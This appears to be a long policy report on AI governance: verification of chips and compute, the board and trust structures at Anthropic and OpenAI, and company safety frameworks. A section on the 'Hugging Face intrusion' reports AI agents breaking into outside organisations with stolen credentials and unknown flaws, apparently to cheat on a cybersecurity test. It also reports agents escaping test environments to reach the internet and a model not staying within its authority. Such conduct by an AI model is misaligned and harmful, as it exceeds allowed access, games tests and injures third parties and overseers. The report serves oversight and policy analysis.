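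Chipmakers have given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

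Nvidia has since answered part of the question with its Fleet Intelligence software, which reports the identity and location of chips and has been generally available free of charge since May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia said it would make the software mandatory for "neoclouds", companies specialising in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS uses the records in its audits and that Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites.

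The 100,000 chips the software covers equal about 2.5% of Nvidia's estimated shipments in 2023 alone. The software sends no data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled chips by itself, according to TechCrunch reporting in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for refusing to install the software. So the software shows that location checks work with operators who cooperate. A smuggler won't install it, and investigators will notice the missing chips only if they have a complete list of the chips that should be reporting.

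### Sensors, staff and cost

Because any one check can fail, Baker and colleagues propose six that work largely independently. The first is security features in the chips. Two more use separate devices that inspectors could add to existing data centres: network taps, which record samples of the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies.

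Inspectors use the sensors to estimate how much computing a cluster did, then compare the estimate with what the developer declared. In the earlier run of 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the chips did useful work 40% of the time. If the developer claims the figure was only 30%, it declares about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and has 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the EU's threshold, left for a secret project. Inspectors can catch this only if their estimates are precise enough to tell 30% from 40%. Baker and colleagues list improving such estimates as one of the remaining research problems.

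Baker and colleagues expect measures that rely on people to need relatively little preparation, and the United States is close to having a whistleblower programme for chip smuggling. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would pay informants 10–30% of the fines collected from illegal chip exports and make BIS investigate credible reports within 60 days, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. It then went to the House. The bill would not reward someone who reported an illegal training run on legally purchased chips, but a similar scheme could. The success of such a scheme would depend on how many people knew about the run and how loyal they were, so it should work better in a company with many engineers than in a small military team.

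Baker and colleagues think the chip features and added devices will probably remain possible to evade until research and infrastructure advance substantially. Their most concrete cost estimate is for replacing chips whose security proves inadequate. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, about a sixth of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest in 2026. The total stock is now much larger than 4 million, so replacing all of it would cost far more. This makes network taps and sensors attractive, because inspectors could add some versions to old chips.

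### Inference and scattered runs

A developer could claim that a training cluster was only serving customers. Snapshots of the model's weights should help, because the weights stay the same during inference but change constantly during training. Inspectors could also check whether the declared model reproduces a sample of the declared answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from inference, because some chips generate attempts at tasks while others use those attempts to update the weights, and the first group receives the updated weights only occasionally.

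Chips used for scientific work such as climate modelling are a bigger problem for Shavit's scheme. The hardware is the same, and he found no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish this work from training a neural network. Until someone finds one, he would exempt some chips from the snapshots. The scheme could then show only that no forbidden run took place on the chips the owner had agreed to have monitored.

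Spreading training over many sites mainly defeats the search for buildings. If a developer divides 20,000 chips among 40 sites, each site needs only about 0.7 megawatts and may escape notice. Random sampling from a complete register is unaffected, because each chip is equally likely to be sampled wherever it is. But sampling fails if several companies contribute chips and inspectors sample only one company's chips, so Shavit suggests treating all owners' chips as a single pool.

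Finding a run after it ends may also be too late, because the developer may already have copied the finished model onto unregistered hardware. Inspectors can try to catch the run earlier by sampling continuously and looking for runs at a fraction of the forbidden size, but halving the size they look for roughly doubles the number of chips they must inspect.

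## Protecting a company's mission from its investors

A developer's directors can ask its engineers what a data centre is computing, which outside inspectors have to infer, and can order them to stop. Whether they give that order depends partly on who chose them. In most companies shareholders elect the board, and shareholders lose money when a developer delays a release while its rivals go ahead with theirs. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given some of the power to choose directors to people whose job is to protect the company's mission, though OpenAI's first version of this arrangement collapsed within days of its first serious use.

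### What a public benefit corporation's directors owe

Founders who want to protect a company's mission have to choose its legal form and decide who elects the directors, who can remove them, who can change those rules, and who can sue when someone breaks them. These choices depend on each other. For example, a duty to consider safety means little if investors can replace the directors who take it seriously. The right to appoint directors is also weak protection if shareholders can vote to delete it from the charter, the document that sets out how the company is run.

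Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes that benefit as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

The duty is hard to enforce because the law does not specify how directors should weigh the three interests. Suppose they must decide whether to delay a model for three months at a cost of $10 billion in sales. They can defend a delay by arguing that it serves humanity, or a release by arguing that the revenue pays for safety research and keeps a careful company at the frontier. A Delaware court would accept either decision as long as the directors were informed, had no personal interest in it and chose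 something that a person of sound judgment could approve.

Only shareholders can sue over the balance, so a member of the public who fears a dangerous model can't. The shareholders suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's first closing price, $2 million bought about 20,600 shares, so a large fund could easily qualify. But most investors have more reason to complain about too much caution than too little.

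The legal form therefore allows restraint but doesn't require it. This permission makes little difference to most decisions, because directors of an ordinary company can usually defend a delay as good for long-term profits. It matters more when restraint clearly won't pay, such as when directors refuse the highest bid for the company because they don't trust the bidder with its models.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's main company has been one too since October 2025, and OpenAI's foundation appoints its whole board. It is therefore doubtful that Anthropic's status is "a bigger deal than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation", as Axios called it. The two companies differ in who holds the votes.

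### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October 2026 describes five classes of share. The details here come from Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and from NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, up to 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
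| E | Employees other than the founders | On limited matters only | No |
| F | Founder LLC, which the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. It has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that it is a "purpose trust", which trustees manage to achieve a stated aim rather than to benefit particular people, as in an ordinary trust. At first the trust chose one of the company's five directors, and its share of the board grew over time to a majority.

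When Anthropic published the prospectus, the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and none of the four is best known for work on AI safety, which supports his view. They could still take expert advice, but they may find it harder to overrule founders who have spent their careers on the subject.

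The founders' Class F share is much newer. Anthropic's first confidential draft prospectus did not include it, but a later draft did, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). The founders decide by majority how to vote the share. If they can't reach a majority, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public's Class A shares. The share has no expiry date, but it disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days.

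Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four founders can control the share. If only three founders remained, two would be a majority and could direct 50.1% of the general vote.

Anthropic's seven founders together hold about 10% of the company, and Lichtenberg reports that each can keep a say over the Class F share after giving away 98% of their stock. If all seven gave away that much, they could outvote everyone else while owning 0.2% of the company. They have pledged to give away 80%. For now, each founder also votes Class A shares that carry 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Combined with the Class F share, this gives the founders about 61% of the vote when they vote together.

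The founders' share carries no vote on the directors whom the trust elects, so The Legal 500's description of it as carrying 50.1% "on everything put to stockholders" is too broad. The newsletter also links Anthropic's status as a "controlled company" to the founders' share, whereas Anthropic attributes it to the trust's power over the board, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. This status exempts Anthropic from some Nasdaq governance rules. The company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee that handles board nominations, where independent directors would normally sit.

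The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that when the founders' share ends, Anthropic will split its board into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. Ordinary shareholders will then fill the seats that the trust doesn't control, but replacing all of those directors will take them several years. The trust's share doesn't expire, so its influence should grow as the founders leave.

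### A majority of seats, and a vacancy

The trust had four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board in early October 2026, but it had elected only three of the six sitting directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). They were Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

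The trust's directors could outvote the others four to three once the seventh seat was filled. While it was empty, a disagreement between the two groups would end in a three-to-three tie. Unless he had a conflict of interest, the charter then gave Amodei, as chief executive, the deciding vote, so his side would have won. The trustees can solve this by appointing someone, but they had not done so in five months.

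Earlier versions of Anthropic's charter required approval from 61% of directors, or from the director elected by preferred shareholders, for matters on a list that the company kept secret. Four directors out of seven is only 57%, so the trust's directors could not have approved those matters alone. loops found no such rule in the charter of autumn 2026, although a private agreement with investors may still contain something similar.

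### Who can alter the trust

Commentators disagree about whether anyone can overrule the trust, partly because they have relied on different documents. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examined an earlier charter and concluded that Anthropic could not take away the trust's powers as long as the Class T share existed. loops reached a similar conclusion about the charter of autumn 2026, under which nobody can convert the share into ordinary stock unless the trust agrees. Delaware law adds another obstacle, because shareholders can normally amend a charter only after the board approves the change.

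But the charter protects only the share. A separate trust agreement governs the trustees who vote it, and Anthropic had not published that agreement when loops wrote. Someone with the power to change the agreement might replace the trustees without changing the share.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued before the listing that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. In June, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported a claim by Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate, that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. Fried approves of this power because he thinks trustees who fear removal will not push investors too far.

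Fried was describing Anthropic before it added the founders' share. Mowshowitz, who read the public prospectus in October, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' Class E stock, which votes only on limited matters, fits that reading. If he is right, outside investors have lost their veto over the trust, and the founders have gained one they can use if enough employees agree. How well this protects the trust depends on how many employees must agree and whether they would side with the trustees against the people who run the company.

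The right to sue is also one-sided. Beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue a careless trustee, but a purpose trust has no beneficiaries. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the trust's designers as saying that the company, and groups of shareholders with a large enough stake, can enforce the agreement. These are the people the trust exists to restrain, and nobody can sue on behalf of the public if the trustees do too little.

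### If the founders wanted a release and the trust did not

If the founders wanted to release a model that the trustees considered too dangerous, the trustees would first have to find out. Anthropic must give the trust advance notice of certain actions, and loops gives as examples transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. An ordinary product launch is neither of these, so the trustees would probably have to rely on the directors they elected to tell them about one. Two of those directors, Liddell and Narasimhan, made up the board's safety and risk committee in October.

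The trustees cannot cancel the release or dismiss Amodei themselves, but they can ask the directors they elected to do so. If those directors refuse, the trustees can remove them and elect others. The founders cannot use their 50.1% to prevent this, because the Class F share has no vote on those seats. A full board could then vote four to three to stop the release, and could dismiss a chief executive who ignored the vote.

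All this takes time, and if the founders noticed what was happening, they might release the model first. Anthropic could still withdraw a closed model from customers afterwards, but some of them would already have used it. A standing rule that the trust's directors must approve any major release would remove the time pressure.

The founders could also respond by seeking the employees' votes to overrule the trust, if Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly, or by threatening to leave and take much of the staff with them. The trust could therefore formally stop the release, but its decision would last only if enough employees accepted it. Nobody has tested this at Anthropic. Amodei himself announced November's delay in training the next model, so the trust did not have to overrule anyone.

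### What investors bought on 19 November

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company had sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and they closed that day at $97.17, up 17%, valuing the company at about $1.27 trillion based on the shares then outstanding. A PitchBook analyst quoted in The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) said investors placed orders for about six times the number of shares available.

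Axios had suggested in June that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the company's public purpose. The strong demand shows that a developer can raise a record sum while telling buyers that their votes will almost never change the outcome. It doesn't prove that investors paid full price, because nobody can observe what the shares would have sold for with ordinary votes.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to train and release models and said the company would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The share structure makes this promise easier to keep because it prevents shareholders from voting him out, but it also protects his position if he breaks it.

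### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's board had more formal power in 2023 than Anthropic's trust has now. OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary. Its directors had no duty to increase profits, and no investor could outvote them. In November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had lost their confidence.

Altman returned five days after the board dismissed him. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes a pressure campaign by Microsoft, then OpenAI's main investor, by venture capital firms and by OpenAI's own staff. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many held equity in the company, which was worth more than $80 billion, and the dismissal seemed likely to destroy much of that value. Most of the directors who had dismissed Altman left the board.

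The directors could dismiss Altman, but they could not make the staff work for his successor. Without the staff, they would have controlled a company that could not build anything, so nobody had to outvote them or defeat them in court.

Fried argues that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Altman stayed, the directors most concerned about safety left, and several safety researchers later followed. Fried is probably right about the outcome, but the case may not be a fair test of every board with such powers. The directors gave very little explanation at the time, so employees who might have supported them had little to weigh against the loss of their shares. Safety was also only part of the dispute. Former directors have since testified that Altman misled them, which points to a separate weakness, since a board can't use its powers well if the chief executive controls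 what it knows.

### OpenAI's bargain with two attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, which made it easier to raise money. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control. Because the nonprofit is a charity, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could go to court to protect its purpose. Both agreed not to oppose the change if OpenAI met certain conditions.

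The Foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove every director of the company. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This removes the problem of unweighted interests for such questions. In the earlier example, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the $10 billion. They could still avoid the rule by treating a risky launch as a purely commercial matter.

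The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a risk and halt a release even if the model's risks fall within OpenAI's own thresholds. The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. OpenAI must tell Delaware's attorney general in advance about major changes to its governance.

These powers are more direct than those of Anthropic's trust, which can stop a release only through the directors it elects. OpenAI also has outside enforcers that answer to the public. The weak point is that nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board, so the same people mostly supervise themselves. Fried also says that Altman picked them. He doubts that they will do anything drastic soon, but he worries that over decades, successors with different views could harm investors, who cannot remove them.

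Critics also noticed that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. Fried considers this minor because the attorneys general's safety conditions still apply.

The conditions could also change. OpenAI may sell shares to the public as early as 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Fried expects that OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to relax the agreement if investors balk at the structure. The demand for Anthropic's shares weakens OpenAI's case for relaxing it, although Anthropic's investors accepted control by founders who also own a lot of stock.

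Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and helped fund it, sued over its turn towards profit. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026, which left the attorneys general as the most important outside check on OpenAI's structure.

### Founder control without a guardian

The other leading American developers have no body like the trust or the Foundation.

| Developer | Legal form of the controlling company | Who decides board elections | Mission body that can overrule management |
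|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | The trust for a majority of seats, the founders for the rest | The trust, through its directors |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation, under a nonprofit | The OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation and its safety committee |
| Google DeepMind | Ordinary corporation (Alphabet) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders | None |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Mark Zuckerberg | None |
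| xAI | Ordinary corporation (SpaceX) | Elon Musk | None |

DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, then spent years asking for a legal structure that would make it more independent. Google ended those talks in 2021. A research laboratory owned by a larger company has little to bargain with except its researchers' ability to leave.

Musk founded xAI as a benefit corporation under Nevada law in 2023. The company gave up that status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. Delaware benefit corporations can also drop the status, normally with the approval of the board and a simple majority of the votes. At Anthropic, the trust's directors and the founders would both have to agree to the change.

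Investors sometimes press a company to be more cautious, because an accident or a scandal can lose them a lot of money. A founder who cannot be outvoted can ignore their warnings, and Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta shows the risk. For years Meta resisted investors who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

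Anthropic divides control among seven people, which should help if one of them behaves badly but would help less if all seven make the same mistake. They left OpenAI together, have worked together for years and hold similar stakes, so they may well misjudge a risk in the same way.

### Does a guardian help?

People who defend these structures point out that shareholders ordinarily elect a company's directors, but a dangerous model could harm people who own no shares. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic presents the trust as a way to adapt its governance to this problem by giving people with no financial interest in the company a say over who runs it.

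Fried and Reiter call the opposing argument "the Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted an independent board that could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board refused to renew the licence of the company selling Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell there, which the board had tried to prevent. Unilever later separated its ice cream business from the rest of the company.

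Unilever's market value fell by $20–26 billion in the months after the decision, but the independent board probably didn't cause all of that fall. Unilever's unpopular bid for a large consumer health business became public in January 2022, within the same six months. The case is better evidence that an owner can get around an independent board than of how much the board cost Unilever.

Fried knows of only three companies that have given guardians the power to override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two of these arrangements failed, but three cases are too few to show that such structures usually fail. Fried prefers Anthropic's version to OpenAI's because its trustees had a reason to compromise. He adds that seeking their approval can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. That is a drawback for investors, but delaying a risky release may be the purpose of the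 arrangement.

Some evidence suggests that founder control, at least, does not deter investors or lower their returns on average. Of 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that since 1980, technology companies with multiple share classes had beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years as public companies, while those with a single class had trailed by 2.4 points. The difference may arise because founders of promising companies can demand better terms. Ritter's figures measure returns to shareholders, not harm to anyone else.

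Both failures came from people the guardians had no power to hold. Anthropic is less vulnerable than OpenAI was in 2023 to investors threatening to withhold money it needs. It had about $230 billion in cash after the listing, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026), and does not expect to sell more shares for the foreseeable future. The cash equals about a quarter of what it plans to spend on computing infrastructure between now and 2045.

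Suppliers have more leverage because they provide the chips and data centres that Anthropic runs on. Amazon and Google will be among Anthropic's largest shareholders, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Google led the private placement. The Class N stock keeps some of these suppliers from voting, but a supplier that disliked a decision by the trust could still offer worse terms on the next contract.

The structure stops outside investors from voting against a delayed release, but the founders and staff who would have to carry out the delay would still lose money by it, because they gain when the share price rises. Each founder sold about $280 million of shares in the offering and kept a stake worth more than $20 billion. Giving away 80% of that stake would leave each with several billion dollars. Many employees became millionaires on paper and have a similar interest in a quick release.

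A company could easily reduce some of these weaknesses. Anthropic's trustees could keep every board seat filled and publish the full trust agreement with any changes, and the company could commit to telling them about each major release in advance. The trustees could also explain their reasons to employees early in a dispute, which OpenAI's directors failed to do. Giving an outsider the right to sue is harder, because founders and investors would both have to accept an enforcer they cannot remove. OpenAI accepted the attorneys general as enforcers only because it had begun as a charity.

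## Writing company safety commitments that survive competition

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's foundation can hold a company to its promises only if they can tell when the company has broken them. Most frontier developers put their promises in a safety framework, a published policy stating which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model has them. These promises are weak mainly because each developer writes its own framework and can rewrite it.

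### What a framework has to specify

A complete framework specifies a capability, a threshold, a test, the response if the threshold is crossed, who decides whether that response is good enough, and who can amend the text. The table shows these parts for one danger, AI that speeds up AI research, in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Part | Anthropic's version |
|---|---|
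| Capability | AI that automates or dramatically speeds up the work of large, top-tier research teams |
| Threshold | Two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in a single year |
| Test | None fixed in advance |
| Response | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, checks on the models' behaviour and a published risk report |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy |
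| Who may amend | The board, on a proposal from the same two people, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |

Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because the best ones kept changing. That is reasonable, but it makes a breach hard to prove. In February 2026 the company admitted in its log of policy changes that ruling out that one of its models had reached an earlier version of this threshold took assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

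In April the company clarified that the threshold refers to progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. If AI doubled researchers' productivity but a chip shortage delayed their experiments, capabilities might improve much less than twice as fast, and Anthropic would still be below the threshold.

Even the clearer wording left room for judgement. On 9 November, Anthropic published a report concluding that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a model and the second is about the company's research.

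METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had access to Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That rate resembles the policy's threshold, but someone could also have used the estimate to argue that Anthropic had not reached it, because the policy compares progress with 2018–2024 and METR credited AI with much of the increase but not all.

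Anthropic issued four versions of the policy between February and May 2026. One of them strengthened the trust, whose trustees can now request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the choice of reviewer. But the company only has to consult them about amendments. A firmer rule would require the trustees' consent to any amendment that weakens a promise, and would delay the amendment from taking effect for six months, so that the company could not drop a promise as soon as keeping it hurt the business.

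### When a rival releases without equal safeguards

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all left room in their safety commitments to respond to a less careful rival, but they differ in what they must establish before doing so.

OpenAI's clause, added in April 2025, allows it to adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause when it appeared. Being more careful than the least careful developer is a low standard, so most of the protection comes from the requirement about overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself.

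Google DeepMind included a looser clause in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, writing that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promises to delay its models in two situations. First, if it has or will soon have a model past the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their overall standard of safety, delaying its own models if necessary.

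Anthropic's policy does not commit it to delay when a close rival has weak safeguards, or when Anthropic cannot tell how good the rival's safeguards are. US developers are only a few months apart, so this is probably the usual situation. But if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to risks that other developers create anyway, it must explain the comparison in its risk report, and the board and the trust must both approve the report.

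Anthropic's second promise is a conditional commitment, which can solve an assurance problem if developers can check on each other. But the promise depends on strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive company is enough to free Anthropic from it. OpenAI's clause works better under uncertainty because its safeguards stay in place until OpenAI confirms that a rival has released something dangerous. Someone drafting a new commitment could copy that default and have an outsider confirm the rival's release.

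### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer) if its safety work fell behind. The second version, in October 2024, kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic said it made the change because of a collective action problem. The risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while the others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

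Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken a promise many people had relied on when making important decisions. He argued that if Anthropic had meant the pledge to depend on its rivals, it could have written that in 2023. In a second article he described the new version as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time and outsiders can only trust that it won't.

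*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, was more sympathetic. GovAI preferred honesty about the company's constraints to a commitment that Anthropic would not follow. It also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

The race models support Anthropic's claim that pausing alone may achieve little, though in some of them one company's restraint leads its rivals to slow down too. The models do not explain why Anthropic made an unconditional promise. The company withdrew that promise before keeping it had required any sacrifice, so nobody knows whether it would have kept it under pressure.

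In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of dated safety goals, which it calls "public goals" rather than hard commitments. It has met some early. By 6 October, almost three months before the deadline, it had built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Goals like this take money and staff but don't require the company to hold back a model. A harder goal is to have a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported.

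### The Hugging Face intrusion and the pauses that followed

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are models that carry out long tasks using software tools. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. They were taking a cybersecurity test at the time, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the break-in as an attempt to cheat on it. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated together, and METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

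Other developers then disclosed intrusions by their own models. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed a similar case in August. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal.

| Start or announcement | What the developer stopped | For how long | What prompted it |
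|---|---|---|---|
| August, OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first; the large run resumed on 28 August | An unreleased model reached outside systems during a cybersecurity test |
| August, Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks | The intrusions by Claude |
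| 20 September, OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days | A research model got onto the internet through a configuration error |
| 28 September, OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | The model did not reliably stay within its authority in internal tests |
| 30 November, Anthropic | Initial training of its next model, and general release of new advanced models | At least six weeks for the training | No incident; Amodei cited a higher standard of safety |

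OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their test environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and barred internet access before it resumed training. It found no easy route that agents could have used without its monitors noticing.

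OpenAI's written commitments may have required some of its pauses. Under its 2025 framework, a model at the highest risk level, "Critical", needs adequate safeguards even during development. In August OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and confirmed this in September. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had noted that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to a Critical model. OpenAI therefore decided for itself what to stop and when to restart. It also began work on another version of the framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

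Version 3.0 does not seem to have required Anthropic's November delay, because rivals were close behind. The company had only reserved the right to pause when it saw fit, so in this respect it did better than it had promised. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did, but five weeks later it delayed a model unilaterally.

*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic is using the delay to move more than 100 employees to safety work. The company is also setting up computing systems that better protect its model weights, and it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research. Amodei says he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

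The cost of these pauses is mostly unknown. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in about $7.7 billion in six weeks. The delay should cost much less than that, because customers keep paying for existing models. But more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in that quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, so it can't postpone new ones for long without losing sales.

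Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, adding roughly $190 billion to the company's value. One day's rise does not show what investors thought of the delay itself, but it gives other chief executives less reason to assume that a short delay would lower their company's share price.

These pauses show that developers can stop work voluntarily when the stop is short. Every pause with a known length or end date was shorter than a typical lead of a few months. Anthropic and OpenAI also both stopped some work in August, which limited how much either could gain on the other. The pauses are much weaker evidence that a developer would stop for a year while a rival continued.

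### Checks on earlier promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and several others joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and to define thresholds of intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

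Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published by late 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who is responsible. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored only 52%. The scores measure only what companies wrote, so a company could score well without following its framework.

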